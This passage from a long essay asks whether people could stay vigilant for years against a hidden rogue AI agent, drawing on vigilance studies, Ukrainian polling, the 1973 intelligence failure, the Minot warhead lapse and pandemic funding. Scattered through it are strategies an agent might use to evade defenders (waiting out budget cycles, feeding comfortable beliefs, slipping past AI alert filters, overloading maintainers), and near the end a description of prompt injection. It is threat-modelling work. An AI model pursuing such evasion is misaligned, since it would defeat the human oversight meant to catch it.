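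The effect is often weak, perhaps partly because people don't regard a near miss as a false alarm. A tornado that passes ten miles away confirms that the forecasters were watching something real. People also lose little by sheltering in a basement for half an hour. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, but a false warning about a hidden AI agent could make people doubt both the warning system and the agent's existence. Acting on the warning might also mean shutting down a payment network for a day. The weather studies show that trust can survive repeated false alarms, but they may understate the problem for warnings about AI agents.

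### Whether high stakes keep people alert

In theory, high stakes should make up for rarity. An analyst who wants to keep expected losses as low as possible should report an event when the evidence is at least this many times likelier under an attack than under a harmless cause:

*threshold = (harmless events ÷ attacks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

If one event in a hundred is an attack and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 99. If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1, the same as if half of all events were attacks and both mistakes were equally bad. This applies the survival argument to a single analyst, and it has the same weakness as the idea that people should make any sacrifice. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.0001, and the analyst should report nearly everything, which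 is more than her colleagues could investigate.

People respond only partly to stakes when they search. In experiments described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for finding them were larger. But when the better-paid targets were also the rarer ones, rarity influenced how people searched more than reward did.

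Knowing why a task matters can help too. Kunar and colleagues asked novices to find cancers in breast X-rays, 4 per cent of which showed one. Half read an emotive passage about the harm missed cancers do, and the others read a neutral one. The first group missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced misses when people searched for letters, but not when they searched for cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the people searching for cancers may already have been motivated. Each group had only 20 people, and none was a doctor.

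These results concern the overall level of performance, but a long campaign also depends on whether performance declines, and how quickly. Suppose a team catches 80 per cent of attacks and loses two percentage points a month. If a bonus raises the catch rate to 90 per cent but doesn't slow the decline, the rate will be back at 80 per cent after five months, and an agent that can wait will have been delayed only that long.

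Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, studied the decline in vigilance directly. Participants watched scenes fade into one another, with a new one every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up one scene in ten. Esterman's group had previously found that steady rewards improved overall performance but did not slow the decline. They suspected this was because less and less money remained at stake as the task went on.

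In the new experiments, participants began with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they mistakenly pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for a single mountain with a green border, which could appear at any time. In fact it always appeared after ten minutes, so the full $18 stayed at stake until then. The table shows the average fall in sensitivity per minute. Each experiment had 17 or 18 participants.

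| First task | Fall per minute | Second task | Fall per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 0.08 | One large loss | 0.01 |
| One large loss | 0.105 | Small losses | 0.07 |
| No money at stake | 0.105 | One large loss | 0.003 |
| One large loss | 0.033 | One large loss | None (rose by 0.017) |

People who had practised the task kept up their performance when they faced a large loss. Those who faced it in their first task got steadily worse in one experiment, but not clearly so in another. Esterman and colleagues conclude that a depleted store of attention cannot fully explain the decline. People seem to compare the task with whatever else they could be thinking about, and their attention drifts when the task is worth less.

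This is some of the best evidence that the survival argument holds for individuals, because extinction, like the single large loss, stays just as bad however long the watch has lasted. Esterman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people got worse at a task over two hours, then recovered when offered a reward. That fits the idea that tired defenders can rally once they see what is at stake.

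But the participants had advantages that defenders would lack. They knew that the test would come within minutes, what it would look like and what they would lose. An analyst watching for a rogue agent may never face the decisive attack, and if she does, it won't have a green border as the test did. If she thinks there is only a one in ten thousand chance of it coming on her shift, her perceived stakes that night may be small. Steady attention over ten minutes is also weak evidence that attention would hold for ten years.

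Motivation can wear off. In two studies in *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025), people increasingly turned to other media during a dull memory task, and their performance fell. Motivating instructions slowed both changes but didn't stop them. In the second study, participants also reported less motivation over time, even when they had received those instructions. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) concludes that no single theory explains the decline, and that motivation, mind wandering and limits on attention probably all contribute. High stakes should therefore help people stay attentive, but not indefinitely.

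### Attention under attack in ordinary cybersecurity

Criminals already exploit tired or distracted people. Many organisations ask employees to confirm each login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these requests over and over, sometimes at night, until the employee approves one by mistake or to make them stop. The attacker needs only one approval, so if each request has a 1 per cent chance of success, 50 requests give the attacker about a 40 per cent chance of getting in.

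As of 2026, many login systems make people type in a number shown on the login screen, so a careless tap is no longer enough. The trick still works where organisations use the older kind of request, and attackers may phone the victim while pretending to be technical support. An employee who receives 50 requests has good reason to report an attack, so an agent trying to stay hidden could not rely on this method for long.

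Security teams have a similar problem on a larger scale. Their software produces alerts faster than people can examine them, and most turn out to be harmless. An analyst with eight hours and 48 alerts can spend ten minutes on each, but with 480 alerts she has one minute for each. She may close some unread even if she is well rested and convinced of the danger. Because she is short of time, another analyst or a better filter would help more than a reminder of what is at stake.

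Many teams now use AI systems to sort alerts before a person sees them. Software doesn't get bored, so this removes some of the causes of missed attacks described above, but it may also introduce new ones. Kunar and colleagues note that accurate computer aids help people find rare cancers, but that people who rely on the aids miss more cancers when the aids are wrong. If an agent learned how to get past the AI filter, analysts would have little reason to look at what the filter had discarded.

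AI can also add to the load. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs inside a vast number of devices. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI tools made it easy to write long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and the maintainers had to check each one. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying, hoping that fewer people would send worthless reports.

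The maintainers still cared about security and continued to accept reports without payment, but they had changed a policy that was using up their time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has since said that fewer of the reports are worthless, but that competent ones, often written with the help of AI, now arrive in such numbers that the team is still under strain. A true report takes longer to deal with than a false one, because someone has to repair the flaw. An agent could therefore overload a small team of defenders with more real problems than they have time to fix, without deceiving them.

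## Public resolve in Ukraine since 2022

Ukrainians have lived under attack since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and most think their survival as a nation is at stake. When the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asks what Russia wants from the war, 60 to 70 per cent regularly answer that it wants to destroy Ukrainians physically or destroy the Ukrainian nation. Anton Grushetskyi, the institute's executive director, gave that figure in RBC-Ukraine's *Fatigue is not surrender* (2025). Pollsters have tracked resolve throughout the war, which makes Ukraine the closest measured case of a whole public under long attack with existential stakes.

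Two series of polls seem to contradict each other. Gallup's polls show that support for continuing to fight collapsed after 2022, but in KIIS's polls, most Ukrainians have usually said they would endure the war for as long as necessary.

### Fighting until victory

Gallup asks whether Ukraine should continue fighting until it wins or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible.

| Year | Fight until victory | Negotiate as soon as possible |
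|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73% | 22% |
| 2023 | 63% | 27% |
| 2024 | 38% | 52% |
| 2025 | 24% | 69% |
| 2026 | 24% | 66% |

Public resolve fell most steeply between 2023 and 2024. The most recent survey was in April 2026, and Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026) describes attitudes as having stabilised for the first time.

Among Ukrainians who wanted to keep fighting, the share who defined victory as regaining all the land lost since 2014, including Crimea, fell from 92 per cent in 2022 to 81 per cent in 2024, according to Gallup's *Half of Ukrainians Want Quick, Negotiated End to War* (2024). Because support for fighting also fell, the share of all Ukrainians who wanted to fight until they had recovered all this land dropped from about 67 per cent to 31 per cent.

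Living near the fighting does not explain the decline in support for continuing the war. Support was lowest in the east and south in 2022, but by 2024 it had fallen by 39 points in Kyiv and 40 points in the west, far from the front line.

Something other than fatigue may explain the change. Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War* (2025) points out that President Volodymyr Zelensky at first ruled out negotiating with Russia and later repeatedly offered to. Two-thirds of Ukrainians approved of him in July 2025, so many may have followed his lead. Ukrainians also had less reason to think more fighting would bring what they had hoped for. The share who expected Ukraine to join NATO within ten years fell from 64 per cent in 2022 to 30 per cent in 2026.

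Gallup interviewed 1,000 people aged 15 or over by mobile phone for the 2024 survey, according to its *Ukraine 2024 Methodology* (2025). A sample of that size has a margin of error of at least 3 points, which is small compared with the 49-point fall. The survey left out areas under entrenched Russian control, where about 10 per cent of the population lives. In 2022, Gallup could still reach people in the areas Russia had seized that year, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Ukraine speaks Gallup listens to voices inside a war zone*. Since the east and south were least keen to fight on, losing part of them from the sample has probably made the fall look smaller than it was.

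### Enduring for as long as necessary

KIIS asks people how much longer they are ready to endure the war. They can answer a few months to half a year, one year, or as long as necessary. KIIS also asks whether Ukraine could withdraw from the part of the eastern Donbas region it still holds, in exchange for American and European security guarantees. The table shows both results for 2026.

| Survey in 2026 | Ready to endure as long as necessary | Leaving the Donbas is unacceptable |
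|---|---|---|
| Late January | 65% | 52% |
| Early March | 54% | – |
| Late April | 48% | 57% |
| 20 July to 3 August | 61% | 60% |
| September | 62% | – |
| October | 63% | 61% |
| 21 November to 2 December | 55% | 61% |

From March onwards, KIIS interviewed between 828 and 1,026 adults by mobile phone for each of these surveys. The surveys exclude people in occupied areas and those who went abroad after the invasion. KIIS gives margins of error of 4.0 to 4.4 points for results near 50 per cent, and warns that wartime conditions add some bias.

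A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either result alone. For October and late November, it is √(4.4² + 4.0²), or about 5.9 points. The fall from 63 to 55 per cent between those surveys is therefore probably real, but the rise from 61 to 63 per cent between August and October could easily be chance.

Hrychyshkina and Balachuk (2026), in *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war*, report that the drop early in the year occurred largely among people who were open to giving up the Donetsk region in return for guarantees. KIIS suspects that this group had high hopes for the peace talks in January and lost heart in February when the talks made no progress. February's gloom and the poor power supply may also have contributed.

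By early August, the share of Ukrainians willing to endure the war had recovered to 61 per cent, although only a fifth of respondents expected the war to end in 2026 (Aris, 2026, *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*). KIIS had seen a similar dip and recovery in 2025. These recoveries are hard to reconcile with the theory that each month of war uses up some resolve. The earlier 17-point fall in three months also counts against the view that existential stakes keep resolve constant, since it happened even though people believed Russia threatened their existence.

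Expectations of success do not fully explain the changes in resolve either. Between late July and September, the share of Ukrainians certain of victory fell from 60 to 47 per cent, but readiness to endure the war barely changed (Doluda, 2026, *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war*).

The latest decline in resolve mostly reflects a rise in undecided respondents, from between 11 and 13 per cent in October to 18 per cent in Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026). The share who would endure only for some months rose from 21 to 24 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Grushetskyi lists attacks on civilians, political pressure and the start of winter as possible causes, and considers the decline modest given these.

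Most Ukrainians are tired. About 70 per cent told KIIS that their mental and emotional health had worsened since the invasion. But RBC-Ukraine's *Готових терпіти війну стільки, скільки потрібно, стало менше* (2026) reports that only 9 per cent in the latest survey called their situation impossible to endure any longer. Another 32 per cent found life hard but endurable, and 56 per cent said things were not so bad or were generally fine. In a 2020 survey by Ukraine's Institute of Sociology, before the full-scale invasion, 34 per cent had called their situation impossible to endure. People may judge hardship against what they have come to expect. The samples also differ, because many who found wartime life unbearable have left the country.

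### Resistance through winter power cuts

In January 2026, Russian strikes on the energy system cut off power, heating and water while temperatures fell as low as minus 25 degrees Celsius. DW (2026) reports that 88 per cent of Ukrainians thought the strikes were meant to force the country to surrender.

KIIS later asked what Ukraine should do if Russia tried this again. Respondents could choose to continue armed resistance, even if some people had to go without electricity, heating or sewage services for a time, or to accept any Russian demands, even if this looked like defeat. Grushetskyi's *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts* (2026) reports that in late August and early September, 77 per cent chose resistance and 12 per cent accepting the demands. Even among people who did not trust the president, 65 per cent chose resistance.

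The result was almost the same in October, after large power cuts had begun. Grushetskyi's *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* (2026) reports 76 per cent support for continued resistance in a sample of 828. The question offered no option between resistance and capitulation, so the result measures refusal to submit and is little evidence of enthusiasm for the war.

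In October 2022, KIIS asked a similar question and found 86 per cent in favour of fighting on. The alternative, opening negotiations quickly and making concessions, was milder than the one offered in 2026, yet only 10 per cent chose it. If KIIS had offered the same alternative in 2026, more people would probably have chosen it, so support for fighting on has likely fallen by more than the apparent 10 points since 2022.

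Grushetskyi argues that the strikes have strengthened resolve by confirming that Russia threatens the nation's existence. He cites a rise in readiness to endure in Kyiv, from 61 to 69 per cent between April and early August, during a campaign of missile strikes on the city. But readiness rose more in the west of the country (11 points) and nationally (13 points) over the same period, and regional samples are small. The figures are better evidence for the weaker claim that the strikes failed to break resolve than for the claim that they increased it.

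### Giving up territory

In May 2022, 82 per cent of Ukrainians surveyed by KIIS agreed that their country should never give up any territory, even if refusing prolonged the war and threatened its independence (University of Colorado Boulder, 2022). The share willing to accept some territorial losses then rose to 19 per cent at the end of 2023 and 32 per cent in May 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians against territorial concessions* (2024). By autumn 2025 it was 38 per cent, while 54 per cent still opposed any concession, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* (2025).

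Gallup's 2024 survey found that 52 per cent of Ukrainians wanted quick negotiations, and that 52 per cent of those people were open to giving up some land. That is about 27 per cent of all Ukrainians, close to KIIS's 32 per cent in October 2024, although the questions were different.

In its latest survey, KIIS tested how much the terms mattered by reading each respondent one of three versions of the Donbas proposal, chosen at random. Russia gets the same land in all three.

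| Version of the deal | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees, with no details | 61% | 33% |
| Ukraine withdraws first, then gets limited guarantees without US troops | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deploy first, with a duty to repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

Between 320 and 355 people heard each version, which gives a margin of error of 7 points. The 24-point gap between the last two versions is too large to be chance. People were much more willing to give up land if they would be safer afterwards. This is some of the best polling evidence for the survival argument, because it suggests that many Ukrainians will give up other things they value to be secure, but will not accept less security in exchange for rest.

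In the earlier table, readiness to endure fell from 65 to 48 per cent between January and April, but opposition to leaving the Donbas did not fall and may have risen a little. KIIS noted in April that many of those who would endure only for a shorter time still rejected territorial concessions, according to UNN's *57% of Ukrainians oppose the withdrawal of the AFU* (2026).

### How both series can be right

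The Gallup and KIIS results are compatible because people can want negotiations without accepting whatever the other side demands. Someone who wants talks to begin tomorrow but would keep resisting if Russia insisted on surrender belongs to both Gallup's 66 per cent and the 76 per cent who would resist through a winter without power. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 42 per cent of Ukrainians must hold both views, since 66 and 76 add up to 142. The surveys were six months apart, so this figure is only approximate, but the overlap must be large.

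The terms that Ukrainians accept fit this reading. Doluda reports that in September 2026, 69 per cent of respondents would have supported an immediate ceasefire along the current front line if Ukraine did not legally recognise the occupied land as Russian, continued to strengthen its army and kept its path to the European Union and NATO. A year earlier, KIIS had described to respondents a plan on Russian terms, under which Ukraine would cut its army, renounce NATO for good and hand over more cities. Russia Matters reports that 76 per cent rejected it categorically and 17 per cent would have accepted it.

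Ukrainians have lowered their goal from recovering all their territory to keeping a state that can defend itself. But in September 2025, about 60 per cent still thought that Russia would probably attack again, even after a peace deal with reliable guarantees. A ceasefire that gives Ukraine time to rearm may be a sensible response to that belief. A ceasefire with a rogue AI agent would be riskier if the agent was growing faster than the defenders.

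Both series leave out people whose resolve may have been weakest. Re: Russia (2026) suggests that opinion may look more united partly because many who doubted Ukraine's ability to resist have left, and because the occupied eastern regions were more open to Russian influence. If one person in ten had gone and none of them would have endured as long as necessary, KIIS's October figure of 63 per cent would correspond to about 57 per cent of the original population. Willingness to answer is also a problem. In October 2022, KIIS telephoned people it had first interviewed in 2019, and just under 20 per cent took part again, according to PONARS Eurasia's *How reliable are polls in wartime Ukraine*. These gaps could make resolve look too high, but they cannot easily explain why it fell by 17 points and recovered within seven months.

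### Comparison with earlier wars

In *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. A rise from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000, so each early casualty had a larger effect than each later one.

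Gallup's Ukrainian series does not follow that curve. At Mueller's rate, a fall of 49 points would require casualties to grow more than a thousandfold, and Ukraine's have grown far less than that since the autumn of 2022. The steepest fall also came in the third year of the war instead of at the start. The comparison is loose because Mueller used polls on whether entering the war had been a mistake. Americans could also withdraw from wars that never threatened their own country, the difference that Mack's theory emphasises. Ukrainians cannot withdraw in the same sense, and many who want the war to end still refuse to submit.

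A closer precedent for the winter strikes is the bombing of German cities in the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, interviewed several thousand German civilians soon after the war. It found that bombing had lowered their morale, belief in victory and confidence in their leaders, but that they had continued to work efficiently as long as the factories could operate. The Survey attributed this partly to the power of a police state over its people. In Japan, nearly two-thirds of those interviewed said that before the surrender they had come to feel personally unable to go on with the war, but they too had mostly gone on working and obeying. People's feelings about a war can be a poor guide to what they will do, especially when employers and officials continue to direct them.

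Ukrainian behaviour is mixed. RBC-Ukraine reports that almost 90 per cent of people supported the armed forces in some way over the past year and more than half donate regularly. But Aris mentions a riot against conscription in Lviv in spring 2026. A poll on endurance cannot show whether people who want their country to hold out would also volunteer to fight for it.

### Differences from a hidden attacker

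Ukrainians know who is attacking them and don't have to wonder whether a missile strike is a software fault. Most also easily understood the purpose of the strikes on power stations. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) attributes Ukrainians' endurance to the existential nature of the conflict and their fear of occupation. Both depend on a visible enemy keeping the perceived stakes high, which a hidden rogue AI would not do.

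Ukrainians have endured years of deaths, conscription and winters without heating, a much heavier burden than a rogue AI's low-level harassment might impose. Such harassment might cost the world a fraction of a per cent of its output, and protection another 1 per cent. If most people will bear Ukraine's burden when they believe that their nation's existence is in danger, people who believed just as firmly in a rogue AI seem likely to accept the lighter one. Ukrainians also have less at stake than people facing extinction, since individuals can leave the country or live under occupation, and millions have done so.

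This makes Ukraine good evidence that people will make great sacrifices to survive when they recognise the threat, but weak evidence about whether they would recognise a hidden one. The polls also measure what people are ready to endure, not how attentive they are, and a light burden can be easier to neglect than a heavy one. If Ukrainian air-defence crews stopped working, missiles would hit more buildings that night, whereas defenders who stopped searching for a patient AI agent might notice no difference for years.

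## States and agencies that relaxed while the danger remained

The survival argument's fourth premise is that institutions act on what they know, year after year. Ukraine is a fairly easy test of this, because missile attacks keep reminding its officials of the danger. Armies, nuclear bomber crews and health ministries have faced a harder test, because they knew about a grave danger but went months or decades without suffering it.

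### Israel before the war of October 1973

In 1973 Israel had a small regular army and relied on reservists, who needed time to mobilise. Chorev (1996) explains in *Surprise Attack* that Israel's war plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had assured the general staff that he could provide it. Nobody outside the intelligence services knew enough to check that promise.

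Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. President Anwar Sadat called 1971 "the Year of Decision", but no attack came that year, and he made further threats in 1972. Egyptian troops also gathered along the Suez Canal several times without attacking. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli analysts thought Sadat's threats were empty.

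In the spring of 1973, Egypt and Syria again built up forces near their borders with Israel. Zeira expected the threat to subside. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less sure and ordered a partial mobilisation of the reserves in May. No attack followed, and critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary.

By the end of September, almost the whole Syrian army was in position to attack. Egypt was holding its annual manoeuvres, announced well in advance. Units marched to the canal to train, then withdrew, leaving some men hidden behind a sand bank. On 4 October, Egypt announced that it was sending 20,000 soldiers home. Israeli intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and assumed that Syria would not fight alone.

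On 5 October, Israel's leaders were trying to explain why Soviet families were suddenly leaving Egypt and Syria. They put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves. Five of the six senior intelligence analysts covering the two countries now thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders didn't know that. Early the next morning, new intelligence indicated that the attack would come at 6 p.m. It came at about 2 p.m., before most of the reserves could reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

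### False alarms or a fixed belief

One explanation for the delay is that Israel had learned from earlier alarms to ignore this one, as in the laboratory work on false alarms. Zeira later gave a version of this explanation in testimony quoted in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, saying that an officer who sees troops massing for the fourth time takes it for a drill. Chorev cites the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who thinks Zeira became more concerned with avoiding another expensive mobilisation than with giving warning.

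However, three harmless build-ups are not enough to justify much confidence about a fourth. Suppose an analyst starts with no idea how often such build-ups end in war. After seeing three end peacefully, she should still give the next one a one in five chance of being an attack, by a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession:

*(attacks so far + 1) ÷ (build-ups so far + 2) = 1 ÷ 5*

Zeira thought war far less likely than that, so he must have had some other reason.

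The rival explanation is that he and his colleagues held a fixed belief, which Israelis later called "the conception", that Egypt would not start a war until it could neutralise the Israeli air force and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed the failure largely on their persistence in this belief. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* points out that they thought of victory in purely military terms. Sadat only needed to hold some territory for a few days, long enough for the superpowers to force negotiations.

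The two explanations can reinforce each other, since each false alarm seemed to confirm the conception. But if repeated alarms had simply worn the analysts out, most would have missed the signs, and five out of six noticed them. The failure was higher up, with a director who was sure of his theory and leaders who depended on him. Prime Minister Golda Meir later wrote that she had been terrified of war but that the generals around her were far from sure it would come.

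Some historians reject both explanations. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that the reserves mobilised in May for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that Israel's leaders never thought war was imminent that spring. In its account, the conception had broken down in April, when aircraft from Libya and Iraq gave Egypt the means to strike deep inside Israel. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. If this is right, May was not a costly false alarm, and leaders ignored their own instruction a few months after giving it. That would weaken the survival argument's fourth premise more than an honest mistake about Egypt would.

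Kipnis (2023) goes further and argues that the war did not surprise the leadership. On this account, political leaders had decided long beforehand that Israel would not strike first or mobilise its reserves, which would have been a deliberate risk rather than a loss of vigilance.

A low estimate of the chance of war was a poor reason not to mobilise the reserves. If meeting an attack without them would do 50 times as much harm as mobilising them, mobilising was worthwhile at any probability of attack above 2 per cent. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits Elazar with putting the regular army on alert despite Zeira's estimate. But he and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, underestimated how much that army would struggle until the reserves arrived.

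Israel's opponents caused part of this relaxation. An army investigation after the war, described in The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), found that Egypt and Syria knew how much Israel relied on their fear, and fed it plenty of false information about that fear. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, adds that they planted newspaper stories about decaying Soviet equipment near the canal. Chorev, however, says the May crisis was not part of Sadat's plan, and concludes that Israel mostly deceived itself. The case suggests that a rogue AI agent might find it easier to encourage a comfortable belief that defenders already hold than to tire them out.

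### Nuclear warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew believed the missiles had no warheads. Nobody missed the weapons for more than 36 hours, as Senator Carl Levin complained in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008).

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how nuclear warheads were flown from Minot to Barksdale by mistake. Staff at Minot changed which missiles they planned to send, but the documents that crews used each day still listed the original ones, six of which still had warheads. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly. The crew that towed them, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked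 again, but none did. A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

Each of the four groups at Minot could assume that an earlier one had checked, so the checks were probably not independent. If they had been, and each group had skipped its check one time in ten, all four would have skipped it in only one movement in 10,000.

Crews had also been simplifying the work for years. They had started attaching the trailer to the towing vehicle during the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes. They had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles that had no warheads, but now used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature and serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands. Inspectors missed the shortcuts. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the review, told senators that inspections had become too limited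 to show whether units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

The Defense Science Board traced these habits to the nuclear mission's loss of priority after the Cold War. In 1990, a four-star general ran a command devoted to strategic nuclear forces. By 2007, in many headquarters, the most senior people working mainly on nuclear matters were colonels. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically said they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission.

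The Pentagon had received credible reports of this decline for at least a decade but had done little that lasted. In 1995, an advisory committee warned that the bomber force would soon lose its nuclear experience as veterans of the Cold War left.

A second review, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, found a "dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission. Some airmen no longer saw the mission as vital, and the task force wanted leaders to restore their pride in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that this review became a campaign for nuclear weapons. Advocates of a larger nuclear role may well be too ready to blame every lapse on the mission's low priority, but the skipped checks at Minot are not in dispute.

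The Air Force relaxed without any enemy causing it to. The risk of nuclear war had fallen after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it made sense to move people to the wars the Air Force was fighting. But crews also became less careful with nuclear weapons as the fear of war faded, even though a mislaid warhead was as dangerous as before.

### Cheating on missile officers' tests

In 2008, the Defense Science Board found that the crews of land-based nuclear missiles were still tightly focused on their work. Six years later, the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force implicated about 90 officers and removed nine commanders.

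The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of those who cheated could probably have passed honestly. Air Force investigators found that commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100 per cent every time. An independent review for the Pentagon later in 2014 found poor morale and ageing equipment. Leaders kept saying that the nuclear mission came first, but crews did not see this in money, staff or careers.

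The response to the 2007 lapse may have added to the strain. The second review, by Schlesinger's task force, had asked for more frequent and more thorough inspections. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that about three and a half years after the Minot flight, the board was recommending fewer. The 2014 review also criticised a culture of inspection and micromanagement. The nuclear missile officers who cheated to satisfy inspectors resemble tired computer users who get round password rules. No opponent was involved in this case either; defenders can create their own fatigue by demanding perfection in things that are easy to measure.

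### Pandemic money before and after COVID-19

The outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, led to a burst of vaccine research after 2003, but interest faded when the disease disappeared. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had produced a possible SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not raise the money to test it in people.

In *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a total of about $6.7 billion in public and charitable research grants between 2020 and 2025, after another coronavirus had caused a pandemic.

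| Year in which grants began | Share of the total | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51% | $3.4 billion |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 39% | $2.6 billion |
| 2023 | 7.4% | $500 million |
| 2024 | 1.7% | $114 million |
| 2025 | 0.5% | $35 million |

New grants in 2025 were worth about 1 per cent of those in 2020. The table exaggerates the fall in spending because it counts each grant in full in the year it began, though researchers may spend the money over several years. It also leaves out company spending. Some decline was sensible, since the world had effective vaccines by the end of 2020 and no longer needed to invent them in a hurry.

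Grants for vaccines meant to work against many coronaviruses are a better test, because these vaccines are mainly protection against the next pandemic. The grants peaked at $199 million in 2022 and fell 87 per cent to $26 million in 2025. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers can now design a new vaccine quickly, which makes preparing one in advance less urgent. But funding for mpox vaccines followed a similar course after the outbreak that began in 2022, reaching $169 million in 2023 and falling to $32 million in 2025.

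The United States supplied about 37 per cent of coronavirus funding up to 2023, but its new grants fell to $51 million in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. Fleming and colleagues blame shifting political priorities, hostility to vaccines and competing crises, so fading fear is only part of the explanation. Relying on a few large funders also encourages others to free-ride.

Broader health budgets are also shrinking. The World Health Organization has cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to One Health Trust's *World Health Day in an Age of Retreat*. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warns that investment has not kept pace with the risk and that development assistance has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. The board was set up in 2018 to watch for this kind of neglect. Its mandate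 ends in 2026, and it has asked governments to create a permanent replacement.

REPPARE's *Closing the deal* (2026) argues that the case for pandemic spending rests on inflated estimates of how likely pandemics are, how much they cost and how well preparation works. If so, the cuts may be returning budgets to a reasonable level. But careful revision of the estimates would not explain why funding for research on a disease surges after an outbreak and collapses within a few years.

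Governments relaxed even though a virus cannot plan a campaign to make them do so. This adds to the case for a rogue AI to stay silent instead of harassing anyone, since after a scare it might only have to wait two or three budget rounds for governments to relax.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers studied the damage each time and judged it an acceptable risk because the shuttle had come back safely. They then used it as the standard for judging the next flight. On an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's rules,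 but their idea of what was normal had gradually changed.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before *Challenger*'s last flight. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster. A spacecraft with that failure rate has about a 70 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so the early record could not show that the risk was acceptable.

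The shortcuts at Minot fit this pattern, since every earlier movement of weapons had seemed to go well without the full checks. Some departures from the rules are improvements, because useless checks waste staff time. But the Defense Science Board complained that crews had changed the procedures without adequate review by anyone above their own base. The crews had never found out which checks they could safely skip.

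Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although it is not. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads them may obey. Companies still let models take consequential actions, and they reduce human oversight because nothing goes wrong most of the time. Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care until prompt injection caused serious economic harm.

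Near misses can make this worse. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* points out that because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, people can take it as proof that the danger is exaggerated. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, made threats it had no means to carry out, many people shared them as jokes and got used to them.

Nobody was trying to make NASA complacent, and AI companies relax mainly because their products are useful and oversight is expensive. But a good safety record is less reassuring when the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. A weak seal has some chance of failing on every flight, so each safe flight is at least a little reassuring, whereas an attacker can wait until a company has given its AI system access to something valuable.

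### Whether one fear displaces another

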